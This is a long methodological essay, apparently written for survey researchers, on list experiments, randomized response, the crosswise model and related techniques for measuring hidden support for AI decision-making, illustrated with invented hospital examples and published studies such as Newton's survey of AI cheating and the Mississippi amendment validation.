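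A simple check can reveal such behaviour. An extra statement can leave a person's count unchanged or raise it by one, but can't lower it. So if clearly more people answer 0 or 1 on the long list than on the short one, the first assumption has probably failed. In the hospital example, 70 people gave those answers on the short list and 49 on the long one, so the example passes. The Spanish list also passed a test of this kind. Passing doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

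The second assumption is most doubtful when the list fails to conceal a respondent's answer. A hospital employee who answers 5 has agreed with everything, including the AI statement, and one who answers 0 has rejected everything. Answering 5 could embarrass a doctor whose colleagues distrust AI, and answering 0 could embarrass an engineer whose managers are enthusiastic about it. Either may change the number to avoid being exposed. Blair and colleagues give the example of a survey after Kenya's 2007 election, in which 12 people gave a revealing answer by saying that all five statements on their list applied to them, including that they had received money from a party or politician.

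Counts between the extremes also reveal something about individual answers. Of the 162 staff who answered 3 on the long list, about two-thirds accept AI decisions, compared with 31% of staff overall. A head physician who knew roughly how people answer the harmless statements could make a fair guess about whether someone who answered 3 accepts AI decisions. The more predictable the answers to the harmless statements are, the more precise the estimate becomes and the worse the list conceals individual answers. Adding a fifth harmless statement that about half the staff agree with would conceal individual answers better but make the estimate less precise.

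### Using two lists

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements. Half the people see the sensitive item on the first list, and the other half see it on the second. For each list, researchers subtract the average count in the group without the sensitive item from the average count in the group with it, then average the two differences. Because everyone sees the sensitive item once, the variance is roughly half that of a single list. In the hospital example, the standard error would fall from 4.3 points to about 3.

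Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025), in *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, used this design in Chile with three sensitive items about comfort with a gay person as a subordinate, close co-worker and supermarket cashier. They chose the harmless statements so that people with a high count on one list would tend to have a high count on the other, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the sensitive item from differences between people. When asked directly, people underreported their discomfort by 15 to 23 points, and the gap was largest for supervising a gay employee.

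The second list also provides a check. If one list gives an estimate of 20% and the other 45%, with standard errors of 5 points each, the harmless statements are probably affecting the result. Listo and colleagues also tested their questions in interviews beforehand. They mention that a Mexican list experiment by Gutiérrez and Rubli, on working with straight people, gave a lower figure than the direct question, possibly because people misinterpreted the item.

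### Adding a direct question

People who openly say they accept AI decisions have already answered, so the list is needed only for the rest. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, use this to get a more precise estimate. Everyone answers both a list and a direct question, and then

share who accept = share who say yes directly + (share who say no directly × list difference among those who say no)

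At the hospital, 22% say yes when asked directly. Suppose that among the 78% who say no, the average count is 0.115 higher on the long list. The estimate is then 22% + (78% × 0.115), or 31%. The second term, 9 points, is the hidden support. With 1,000 staff answering both questions, the standard error of hidden support would be about 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 in the earlier calculation, which needed 2,000 people.

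This works only if nobody falsely says yes to the direct question. At a company where employees profess enthusiasm for AI to please their managers, some of the people counted in the first term don't really accept AI decisions, and the estimate will be too high. Aronow and colleagues warn that the condition is doubtful where different groups face opposite pressures. Because the method asks everyone the direct question, they also advise against using it where admitting the sensitive view would put people in danger.

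Researchers tried combining a list experiment with direct questions in a survey of 1,014 US adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. When the direct questions came first, combining the two reduced the variance by between 14% and 67%, with larger reductions for items that more people openly agreed with. For an item on nuclear power, which 66% openly supported, the standard error fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. For the statement that Muslims shouldn't be allowed to teach in public schools, which 11% openly agreed with, it fell only from 8.1 to 7.4. The method would therefore add little precision when measuring support for AI making diagnoses on its own, which only 3% of Americans openly accept.

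The combination also allows a test. Among people who say yes directly, the average count should be exactly 1 higher on the long list, because the sensitive item applies to all of them. When the direct questions came first, two of the five lists failed this test. The difference for watching CNN, a television news channel, was only 0.70. The CNN estimates also show how unreliable a single list can be. Among participants who got the direct question first, 44% said they watched CNN, and the list estimate was 34%. Among those who got the list first, 50% said so directly, and the list estimate was 65%. Few people have a reason to hide whether they watch CNN, so the gaps of −11 and +15 points probably reflect chance and miscounting.

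Asking the list question first can still affect answers to the direct question. People who had just seen the long list were 13 percentage points more likely to say directly that they watched CNN, and 9 points less likely to say they supported nuclear power, than people who had seen the short list. Aronow and colleagues recommend randomising which question comes first so that researchers can measure such effects.

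If staff can meet in person, a ballot may work better than any list. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, asked 8,385 people in Egypt whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Each person answered a direct question and a double list. They also cast a ballot by marking an unsigned sheet, folding it and mixing it with other people's sheets in a transparent bag. The ballot estimates were close to the list estimates and about as precise as those from the direct question. In a test of whether job programmes had reduced men's plans to migrate, the ballots showed a clear effect and the lists showed none. A hospital could pass a bag around at staff meetings, although people in a department of four might still guess who wrote what.

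### Careless and automated answers

The two assumptions concern people who are trying to answer, or trying to hide. Others click on any number to finish sooner. Ahlquist (2018), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, points out that such errors don't cancel out between the groups, because the long list offers one more number to choose from. The direction of the error depends on how careless people answer:

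| What careless people do | Difference they produce between the lists | Estimate moves toward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any number at random | 0.5 | 50% |
| Give the same number on either list | 0 | 0% |
| Give the highest number available | 1 | 100% |

Adding one statement to a list raises the average number of random picks by half a point, however long the list is. The average rises from 2 to 2.5 when a list goes from four statements to five, and from 10 to 10.5 when it goes from twenty to twenty-one. This contradicts Ahlquist's claim that the problem with random picks disappears as lists get longer.

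Random answers distort a list experiment most when few people hold the opinion being measured. Suppose 3% of people accept AI diagnosis without a doctor, both openly and privately, and 10% of people pick a random number on the list. The estimate will be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50%, or 7.7%. Random answers to a direct yes-or-no question also move the result toward 50%, so if people were equally careless with both questions, estimated hidden support would still be zero. But a list takes more effort, so more people may answer it at random. If only 2% answer the direct question at random, its result is 3.9%, and the survey shows almost 4 points of hidden support that doesn't exist. The crosswise model has a similar weakness.

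Researchers can reduce this error by adding a placebo item, a statement that nobody would agree with, to the short list. If they add "Patients should pay a fine for arriving on time", both lists have five statements, and random answers average 2.5 on each. Careless respondents then move the estimate toward zero, which hardly matters when the true share is 3% but matters more when it is 60%. Researchers also need a statement that nobody will agree with as a joke.

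Some people misunderstand the task. In his pilot, Newton included a practice list of six statements to check that students were paying attention. Only the fifth, "I am a living human being", was true, so the right answer was 1. Many answered 5, apparently giving the true statement's position in the list instead of counting the true statements. Newton then labelled the statements with letters and added an example to the instructions.

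Participants in paid online surveys can also have a language model fill in the questionnaire. Newton screened out bots with a picture puzzle, and checked attention with the practice list and a question about five AI tools that didn't exist. These checks stop simple programs and careless people, but a language model answering as a student could pass the practice list by counting the statement about being human as true.

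A language model that fills in the survey faces no pressure from the head physician, so it may answer the list and the direct question consistently. Suppose 15% of the hospital's responses come from a model that always answers in favor of a human decision. Measured private acceptance then falls from 31% to 26%, professed acceptance falls from 22% to 19%, and hidden support shrinks from 9 points to just under 8. The error in the two percentages is larger than the error in the gap. The standard error also becomes misleading, because 150 answers from the same model aren't independent. Surveys about AI are perhaps especially vulnerable, because developers may have trained a model to give a particular answer on how much AI should decide. Recruiting from a staff register and collecting answers in person protects against model-generated responses better than attention checks do.

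### Newton's survey of cheating with AI

In August 2024, Philip Newton of Swansea University recruited undergraduates in their second year or above through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group of 616 students saw six harmless statements. Another 640 saw the same six plus a statement about the past 12 months, "I used AI tools to cheat on any of my university assessments". The first group then answered a direct question about cheating.

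| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted cheating directly | 8.87% | 1.05 |
| Cheated, according to the list | 21.92% | 6.48 |
| Gap | 13.05 points | 6.56 |

The direct figure comes from 733 students, because it includes people from the pilot. The 95% interval for the gap runs from near zero to 26 points. Newton concludes that Prolific's promise of anonymity wasn't enough to make students answer the direct question honestly. That may be right, but the gap could also reflect differences between the two questions.

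The direct question offered three answers: "yes", "no", and "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating". More students chose the third (9.4%) than said yes. Students with the long list had no unsure option, so they had to either count the statement or leave it out. If all the unsure students would have counted it, the comparable direct figure is about 18%, and the gap falls below 4 points. If half would have, the gap is about 8 points.

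Students disagreed about what counts as cheating. One who had AI turn research notes into a first draft called it cheating, while another who had AI write an essay plan did not. Questions about AI authority can have the same problem, since people may not know whether an AI system has "decided" something if a doctor glanced at the result. The direct question should offer the same choices as the list, so an "unsure" option should be left out of both or handled separately in the analysis.

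The wording also differed. The list item covered assessments, while the direct question covered cheating "in your academic studies", which could include homework that didn't count toward a degree. This broader wording should make the direct figure higher, so it can't explain the gap.

On the long list, Newton merged the answers 0 and 7 into a single option, "0 or 7", so that students who agreed with all seven statements could answer without revealing that they agreed with the one on cheating. Newton then counted all of these answers as 0, because on the short list 34 students had answered 0 and only one had answered 6. Each student who meant 7 lowers the estimate of cheating by 7/640, or about 1.1 percentage points. There were probably very few such students, and any error makes the estimate too low.

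The merged option also meant that students clicking at random couldn't have produced the gap. Both lists gave students seven answers to choose from, so with "0 or 7" counted as 0, random picks would average 3 in both groups and pull the estimate toward zero.

One weakness is that Newton didn't assign students to the two groups at random. He opened one survey until about 100 people had filled it in, then closed it and opened the other, so that both groups took part at about the same time. The groups look similar, although 26.0% of the first and 22.8% of the second were 30 or older. But if, on average, only 0.1 more of the harmless statements applied to people in the second group than in the first, the estimate of cheating would be 10 percentage points too high.

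Other research fits his result. Newton cites a Vietnamese study by Nguyen and Goto (2024), in which 9.6% of students admitted cheating when asked directly, while the list experiment estimated that 23.7% had cheated. In *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students*, Bazer (2025) registered a plan for list experiments with 600 students in the Philippines but has posted no results. With typical lists, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points.

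These list experiments all concern students' use of AI tools or cheating with them, and none measures attitudes toward AI decision authority. A nurse who hides the opinion that AI should be allowed to set appointment dates probably has less to lose than a student who hides cheating, which breaks the rules and could lead to the loss of a degree. Newton's 13 points are therefore a poor guide to how much support for AI authority people might hide.

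### Support for the government in China

List experiments that measure the same thing can give very different results, which casts doubt on the method's reliability. Several researchers have used them to estimate how much people in China overstate their support for the government. The estimates range from almost zero to 28.5 points, with the highest coming from online surveys in 2020.

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) describes earlier list experiments in China. Tang (2016) used face-to-face interviews from 2012–13 with a nationally representative sample, and found a 4-point gap between direct and list-based estimates of trust in the central government. Two later studies with online samples found much larger gaps on similar questions: 28 points in Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) and 25 points in Robinson and Tannenberg (2019). Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018,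 soon after China removed the term limit for its president. People given the short list said how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A separate list covered the term limit.

| | Direct question | List | 95% interval for the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 56% to 97% | 13.7 points |
| Trust local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 46% to 88% | 5.3 points |
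| Support removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 18% to 57% | 22.6 points |

The list estimate is lower than the direct-question estimate each time, so hidden support is negative, as it was at the technology company where employees said they accepted AI when they didn't.

The interval for the list estimate of trust in the central government is about 40 points wide. If the list and direct estimates are independent, the 13.7-point gap between them has a 95% interval from about −7 to 34 points. That range includes both Tang's 4 points and Li, Shi and Zhu's 28. Nicholson and Huang suggest that trust may have become a more sensitive subject after 2013, and also mention the difference between face-to-face and online surveys. Either explanation could be true, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that anything changed.

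The term-limit figures have a problem like Newton's, because the direct question offered a neutral answer and the list did not. Nicholson and Huang excluded the 464 people who chose the neutral answer from the comparison and analysed them separately. The list estimate was that 44% of them supported the change, but the interval, from 19% to 70%, is too wide to show much about what a neutral answer meant.

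People can also remain afraid to answer truthfully in a list experiment. Those who think the authorities monitor everything they do online may trust a list no more than a direct question. If so, the true gap between private and professed attitudes is larger than the estimate. A hospital that surveys its own staff could face a milder version of this problem.

The Chinese results are good evidence that many people overstate their support under strong pressure, since the gaps are all in the same direction, but they don't reliably show how much people overstate it. In most countries, people answering questions about AI also face far weaker pressure.

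### The typical gap

Blair and colleagues combined 264 list experiments from 92 papers, all on subjects where the researchers had expected people to distort their answers. Where researchers expected people to deny something, direct questions gave estimates that were on average 3.5 percentage points lower than those from list experiments, according to the corrected figure in *Errata*. Where they expected people to claim something falsely, direct questions gave estimates 12 points higher.

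| Subject | Direct question minus list, average |
|---|---|
| Selling votes | −8 points |
| Voting in elections | +7 points |
| Racial prejudice | +4 points |
| Support for authoritarian governments | +14 points |

The averages for voting and racial prejudice could easily be due to chance. Rinken and colleagues cite a second analysis of many list experiments, by Ehler and colleagues (2021), which found an average improvement of 8.5 points over direct questions but disappointing results on the most sensitive subjects.

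The first average, 3.5 points, is the closest comparison if people hide their acceptance of AI authority, and the second is the closest if they feign acceptance to please an employer. But the gap varies widely between topics. Blair and colleagues estimate that for a new topic where people might deny something, the true difference could be anywhere from −26 to +19 points. Several researchers also told Blair's team that they had "not found anything" with a list experiment and hadn't tried to publish it, so the published averages may be too high.

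A single list experiment will usually miss a gap of average size. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 people, the bias must exceed 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Differences between groups are even harder to detect. With 2,000 people, private acceptance among doctors and administrators must differ by more than 20 points for researchers to have the same chance of showing a difference. A hospital that runs a typical list with 1,000 staff and finds no gap can be fairly confident that hidden support is below about 12 points, but it can't rule out the 9 points in the example.

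## Running a randomized response or crosswise survey

A list experiment is imprecise partly because half the respondents never see the sensitive item. Randomized response shows the item to everyone and uses a chance device, such as a spinner or a coin, to hide what each person's answer means. Researchers know the device's odds, so they can estimate what share of the group agrees. With the hospital's 1,000 staff, this would reduce the standard error for private acceptance from 4.3 points to about 3.

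That gain depends on people following some odd instructions. If enough of them don't, the survey can show hidden support where there is none.

### Warner's spinner

Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed the original design. Here is how it would work at the hospital, with a spinner that has "agree" on three quarters of its face and "disagree" on the rest:

1. A nurse reads the list experiment's statement about AI setting appointment dates at the skin clinic.
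2. She spins the pointer where the interviewer can't see it.
3. She says "yes" if the pointer lands on her own view and "no" if it lands on the other one.

The interviewer hears "yes" but doesn't know whether the pointer landed on "agree" or "disagree", and so doesn't know the nurse's view.

Let π be the share of staff who agree with the statement and p the chance that the pointer lands on "agree". There are two ways to end up saying yes. A person can agree and see the pointer land on "agree", which has probability pπ, or disagree and see it land on "disagree", which has probability (1 − p)(1 − π). So

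P(yes) = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Multiplying this out gives P(yes) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π, and solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (P(yes) − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 405 of the 1,000 staff say yes, the estimate is (0.405 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 31%.

The share of people who say yes has a variance of P(yes)(1 − P(yes))/n. The estimator divides that share by 2p − 1, which divides the variance by (2p − 1)². Warner showed that the result is the sum of two parts:

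variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

The first part of the variance is what a direct question would have if everyone answered honestly, and the second comes from the spinner. At the hospital, the spinner accounts for 78% of the total variance. The standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question answered honestly.

Researchers can choose p. At p = 1 the spinner always lands on "agree" and the method becomes a direct question, while at p = ½ the answers contain no information. Between these values, a lower p gives respondents more privacy but makes the estimate less precise. With p = 0.75, a nurse who says yes has a 57% chance of agreeing with the statement, compared with 31% for staff in general. Her answer multiplies the odds that she agrees by p/(1 − p), which is 3. Computer scientists use a limit on this factor as a measure of privacy. *Reconciling Privacy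 with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to marks hidden in AI-generated text, reports that randomized response of this type has the lowest variance of any yes-or-no design for a given limit.

Warner also calculated when the extra noise is worth accepting. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 people belong to some group, and that a tenth of its members deny it when asked directly. Counting both bias and sampling error, the direct question's estimate is typically off by about 6.2 points. The spinner method's estimate is off by 3.9 points if p = 0.7, but by 7.9 if p = 0.6. These figures assume that everyone tells the truth when they use the spinner. Warner called whether they do an empirical question.

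### Forced response

Many people would find the spinner confusing because they have to compare their view with where it landed. In the forced-response version, chance decides whether they answer the question. An interviewer at the hospital could say: "Please toss a coin and don't show me the result. If it's heads, say yes. If it's tails, tell me truthfully whether an AI system should set the dates of routine appointments at the skin clinic, with patients able to ask staff to change them."

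Half the staff say yes because of the coin, and the other half answer truthfully:

P(yes) = ½ + ½π, so π = 2 × P(yes) − 1

If 655 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is again 31%, with a standard error of 3.0 points.

The coin protects only people who say yes, because anyone who says no must have tossed tails and rejected the statement. That is fine in a hospital where staff hide their acceptance of AI, but not at a company where engineers hide their doubts. A die can protect both answers if people say yes when they roll a 1, say no when they roll a 6, and otherwise tell the truth. Then P(yes) = 1/6 + 4/6 × π, which is the same as for Warner's spinner with p = 5/6.

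### The crosswise model

The crosswise model replaces the coin with a fact about the respondent's life that the researchers don't know. Respondents read two questions and say only whether their answers are the same or different:

- Was your mother born in January, February or March?
- Should an AI system be able to refuse a loan, if the applicant can ask a bank employee to reconsider?

Someone who would answer yes to both, or no to both, says "same". Suppose 2,000 people take part, 25% of them have a mother born in those months, and 30% privately accept the AI's authority over loans. The expected numbers are:

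| | Mother born January to March | Mother born in another month |
|---|---|---|
| Accept AI decisions | 150 (same) | 450 (different) |
| Don't accept them | 350 (different) | 1,050 (same) |

In total, 1,200 people, or 60%, say "same". With q as the share whose mothers were born in those months,

P(same) = qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)

This is Warner's equation with a birthday instead of a spinner. *When to Protect*, which combines crosswise and direct questions, also notes that the crosswise model is mathematically identical to one version of randomized response. The estimator is therefore

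π = (P(same) − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1) = (0.60 − 0.75) / (−0.5) = 30%

The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000) / 0.5, or 2.2 percentage points. If the same number of people answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage points.

Neither "same" nor "different" looks like an admission. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), in *Pouring water into wine*, contrast this with earlier versions, in which a nervous respondent could always choose the safer answer. An answer still reveals a little, though few respondents will realize it. Among people who say "different", 56% accept AI decisions, compared with 12.5% of those who say "same".

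Researchers need to know q accurately, and the birthday must be unrelated to people's views on AI. If 28% of the mothers were really born in those months, a view that nobody holds would appear to have 6% support. Some people also have to guess because they don't know when their mother was born.

### Random answers and false support

As in a list experiment, careless people may answer at random. Half of them then say "same", which is also what a group with 50% support would do. If a share r of respondents answers this way,

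expected estimate = (1 − r)π + r/2

| True private support | Estimate if 10% answer at random | Estimate if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 32% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 71% |

A larger sample doesn't reduce the error from random answering, which is again largest for rare views. Three percent of Americans openly accept AI diagnosis on its own. If the true private share were also 3%, and 30% of people answered a crosswise question at random, the survey would show 14 points of hidden support when there was none.

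An inattention rate of 30% is high but plausible. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) cites estimates of inattention ranging from 12% to 30% of respondents in crosswise surveys.

Careless respondents may also favour whichever answer comes first. If 10% of respondents always tick "same", the estimate for the loan question falls from 30% to 22%, and if they always tick "different", it rises to 42%. Showing the two answers in random order makes these respondents' answers random, which biases the estimate less and is easier to correct.

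The crosswise model can produce higher estimates of embarrassing behaviour than direct questions without making anyone more honest, because random answers can also raise the estimate. For years, researchers treated higher estimates as more accurate because they assumed that people falsely deny such behaviour but never falsely admit to it. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items from 33 publications and found that the crosswise estimates were on average 4.88 percentage points higher. If 12% of people answer a crosswise question at random, a true share of 10% becomes an estimate of 14.8%, which is almost the same gap.

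### Asking about something nobody has done

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, distinguished honest answers from careless ones by adding questions whose true answer is no for practically everyone. If the method works, the estimate for these questions should be close to zero.

In one study, 1,685 members of a German online panel answered a survey about organ donation and health. A random third answered direct questions, and the rest answered crosswise questions after an explanation and a practice round. Two of the questions were whether people had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, an infection that is very rare in Germany.

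When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received an organ, and 2 of 547 said they had had Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. If random answering alone caused this gap, 16% and 10% of people would have had to answer at random.

The crosswise estimate of excessive drinking in the same survey was 12 points higher than the direct one. Researchers would previously have attributed the difference to people answering more honestly about alcohol. Some of it may be real, but the method overestimated how many respondents had received an organ, so it could also have overestimated how many drank excessively.

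Höglinger and Diekmann couldn't trace the errors to a single cause. The errors seemed to come partly from people rushing through the instructions, partly from unrelated questions with unexpected shares of yes answers, and partly from the lack of a "don't know" option. Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, found crosswise estimates of up to 15% where the true value was zero, and again blamed rushing and the unrelated questions.

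### Correcting the estimate

Atsusaka and Stevenson call a question of this kind an anchor question, and use it to correct the estimate as well as test it. For the loan survey, the anchor could be "Have you ever bribed a bank employee to change an AI system's decision on your loan?" The survey would pair it with a question about whether the respondent's best friend was born in January, February or March.

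If everyone paid attention and nobody had paid such a bribe, 75% would say "same". If 10% answer at random, only 72.5% will. The share of attentive people is

attentive share = (P(same on the anchor) − ½) / (½ − q) = (0.725 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 90%

Here q is the share of people whose best friend was born in those months. The crosswise estimate for the anchor itself, which should be zero, is 5%. If we call this false estimate z, Atsusaka and Stevenson's correction simplifies to

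corrected estimate = (uncorrected estimate − z) / (1 − 2z)

For the loan question, this gives (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 30%. An uncorrected 9.5% becomes 5%. The correction recovers the true share in both cases, but it adds chance error. With 2,000 people, the standard error is about 2.6 points at 30% support and 3.0 points at 5%, so a corrected estimate of 5% could mean anything from practically no support to 11%.

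The correction depends on three assumptions:

- Careless people choose each answer half the time. Shuffling the order of the answers takes care of this.
- The same share of people pays attention to both questions. An anchor that seems absurd could make people read more carefully than they do elsewhere, and the correction would then be too small. Atsusaka and Stevenson advise using an anchor on the same topic that is about as sensitive as the real question.
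- Answering one question doesn't change how people answer the other. Asking about bribes first could make people more suspicious of banks, for example. Researchers can randomise the order of the questions to reduce this risk.

Researchers also have to know the anchor's true share. If 2% of people really had bribed someone, the correction would treat their honest answers as careless and estimate support at about 3% when the true figure is 5%.

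The correction performed well in simulations with between 200 and 5,000 respondents, even when people with the sensitive trait were more careless than others. But the simulated respondents were designed to satisfy the correction's assumptions, so this is weak evidence that real ones would. Excluding careless respondents instead is risky, because those who remain may hold different views from those excluded, and attention checks don't catch everyone who is careless.

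Older surveys have no anchor question, so Atsusaka and Stevenson recalculated their results under different assumed rates of random answering. They tried to include every crosswise study of sensitive behaviour published since 2008, which gave 49 estimates from 21 studies. Many of the studies would show a significant difference from direct questioning only if fewer than 20% of respondents had answered at random.

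### The Mississippi vote

The best way to judge these methods is to compare their estimates with a known truth. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll taken the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6% of the votes were against it. Many people apparently did not want to tell a pollster that they opposed an anti-abortion measure.

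Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used this vote to compare four methods in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016). Interviewers telephoned people in 19 counties who had voted, according to public records, and asked how they had voted on the amendment. The researchers picked counties where opposition was stronger than the Republican vote for governor would suggest, because many voters there were likely to conceal how they had voted. In these counties, 65.3% had voted no.

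One of the methods was an endorsement experiment. Everyone rated the state's governor, but interviewers told a random half that he had campaigned for the amendment. If this made people rate him lower, the researchers took it as a sign that they opposed the amendment. For randomized response, people tossed a coin and said yes if it came up heads or if they had voted yes. The errors below are averages across the counties, weighted to make the respondents resemble the voters:

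| Method | Respondents | Error in the "no" share | Didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | −23.6 points | 19% |
| List experiment | 1,352 | −14.9 points | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | +6.9 points | Under 1% |
| Randomized response | 943 | +4.0 points | 13% |

Randomized response was the most accurate and the most precise of the three indirect methods. The list experiment was more accurate than the direct question but missed most of the concealed votes, and it failed a statistical test of its assumptions.

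The success of randomized response is a little puzzling, because the coin didn't protect the answer that people wanted to hide. Anyone who said no must have tossed tails and voted no, so the answer revealed their vote. People may not have noticed this and felt protected anyway, or some of the errors may have moved the estimate closer to the actual result. Rosenfeld and colleagues began with a practice question on whether people had voted at all. Everyone on the list had voted, so the correct answer was yes whatever the coin showed, but about 8% of respondents said no. If as many people wrongly said no to the question about the amendment, removing their answers would lower the estimated "no" share from about 63% to roughly 50%. However, counties with more wrong answers to the practice question didn't have higher estimates of the "no" vote.

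The coin tosses also look doubtful. Of the people willing to report their first toss, 65% said it was heads. When Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed that some people had claimed heads without tossing a coin, their estimate of the "no" vote fell to 54.9%, about 10 points too low but still much closer than the estimate from the direct question.

The Mississippi county totals could also hide errors about individuals. Höglinger and Diekmann used the crosswise model to ask people whether they had the Abitur, Germany's university entrance qualification, and compared the results with the same people's earlier answers. The method wrongly classified 7% of those without the Abitur as having it. Errors in the other direction almost cancelled this out, so the total looked right.

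The direct question was off by more than 20 points in Mississippi, while direct questions typically fall short of list experiments by 3.5 points. A method with an error of 4 points is a big improvement when the direct question is as far off as it was in Mississippi, but it is useless for the typical gap. The hospital's hidden support of 9 points is between the two.

### Why honest people refuse to say yes

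*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which randomized response often did worse than direct questions. Some of its estimates were lower than the direct ones, and some were negative. This happened because people worried that others would take an innocent answer as an admission.

A doctor at the hospital might think AI should have no say over appointments. If her coin comes up heads, the instructions require her to say yes. But the interviewer doesn't know how the coin landed, and the doctor doesn't want to look like a supporter of AI decisions, so she may say no anyway.

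If some people who toss heads say no instead of yes, the estimate can be negative. Suppose 10% of staff privately accept AI decisions, and all of them follow the instructions. Another 45% reject AI decisions but toss heads, so they should say yes. If a quarter of them say no instead, the share of yes answers falls from 55% to 43.75%, and the estimate is 2 × 43.75% − 100%, or −12.5%. With true acceptance of 31%, the same behaviour gives an estimate of 14%, which is below the 22% who accept AI decisions openly. The hospital would conclude that its staff were exaggerating their support for AI.

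The problem disappeared in the experiments when the behaviour in question was socially desirable, or when John and colleagues presented it that way. This may help explain the good result in Mississippi, where the coin only made people say yes, which was the easier answer. A hospital could copy this by asking whether a doctor or clerk must always set the dates, and telling staff to say yes if their coin lands heads. Nobody would have to feign support for AI, but staff who support it would have to say no on tails, and that answer would fully reveal their view.

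The crosswise model avoids the dilemma because neither "same" nor "different" sounds like an admission. Respondents who distrust the method have no obviously safe answer, so their evasive answers are more likely to look random, and an anchor question can partly correct for random answers.

### Surveys about AI

A search of arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026 found no randomized response or crosswise survey of AI use or attitudes toward AI. The search didn't cover journals or news reports, so one may exist elsewhere. Two surveys from 2025 covered similar subjects but used other methods.

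*Academics and Generative AI* (2025) reports on an online survey of 214 university teachers who use generative AI in their work, conducted in English and Japanese from December 2024 to October 2025. Its premise is that a question such as "Are you ready to fully allow AI?" invites cautious or flattering answers, especially where a university's rules are unsettled. The survey therefore asked less direct questions about numbers, percentages and choices. This may make people less guarded, but it doesn't conceal their individual answers as a coin flip does, and researchers have to infer the attitude from answers to other questions.

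*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, surveyed students on an online computer science degree using direct questions. Of the 66 respondents, 28% admitted using AI in programming classes when they weren't allowed to. Some students who cheated may not have admitted it, but a crosswise question wouldn't have helped much with such a small sample. If a quarter of people had the unrelated trait, the standard error would be about 12 points, so an estimate of 28% would be compatible with anything from 4% to 52%.

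### Choosing between a crosswise question and a list

With 2,000 respondents, a crosswise question has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 for a typical list experiment. If another 2,000 people answer a direct question, the standard error of hidden support is about 2.4 points with the crosswise question and 4.2 with the list experiment. The crosswise question would clearly detect hidden support of 9 points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 14 points, but the list experiment would barely detect it.

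This advantage matters most when between a quarter and three quarters of people probably hold the view, because random answers then add little bias to the estimate. Support for AI decisions that people can appeal may fall in this range. Respondents also need enough time and patience for an explanation and a practice question, and the survey needs an anchor question. Without an anchor question, a 5-point gap between the crosswise and direct results is poor evidence of hidden support.

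For rare views, the crosswise model can be less accurate than a direct question. If 5% of people hold a view and 10% of respondents answer at random, the crosswise estimate from 2,000 people has a total error of 4.9 points. A direct question would be off by about the same amount, 5 points, even if every supporter denied holding the view.

A list is the better choice when people are likely to hurry or find the crosswise instructions strange. Wolter and Diekmann found that for traits no one had, list estimates were on average not significantly different from zero, while crosswise estimates were too high. A list with a placebo item would therefore be safer for measuring support for AI that diagnoses patients on its own. But with 2,000 people, its standard error would be about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 3% who openly accept the idea.

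## Asking people to predict what others think, and paying for accuracy

A nurse who won't say what she thinks of AI decisions may still say what her colleagues think. Asking her this is simpler than using a coin flip or a list of items, and everyone in the sample answers about the sensitive item itself. But it's hard to know whether she is describing her colleagues accurately, repeating what they say in meetings, or assuming that they agree with her.

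### Own view, others' views and others' approval

Researchers can ask hospital staff about the skin-clinic item in three ways, shown here with invented results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you agree that AI should set the dates, if patients can ask staff to change them? | 22% yes when asked directly, 31% when a method conceals their answers |
| How many of every 100 colleagues agree with this? | 15, on average |
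| Would most colleagues think it wrong for someone on the staff to accept this? | 70% yes |

The last two questions ask for second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe or approve of.

The gap between 22% and 31% is hidden support. The gap between 31% and 15% shows that staff underestimate how many of their colleagues accept AI decisions. This can happen because people hide their views, or because the subject never comes up, even if nobody is hiding anything. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one.

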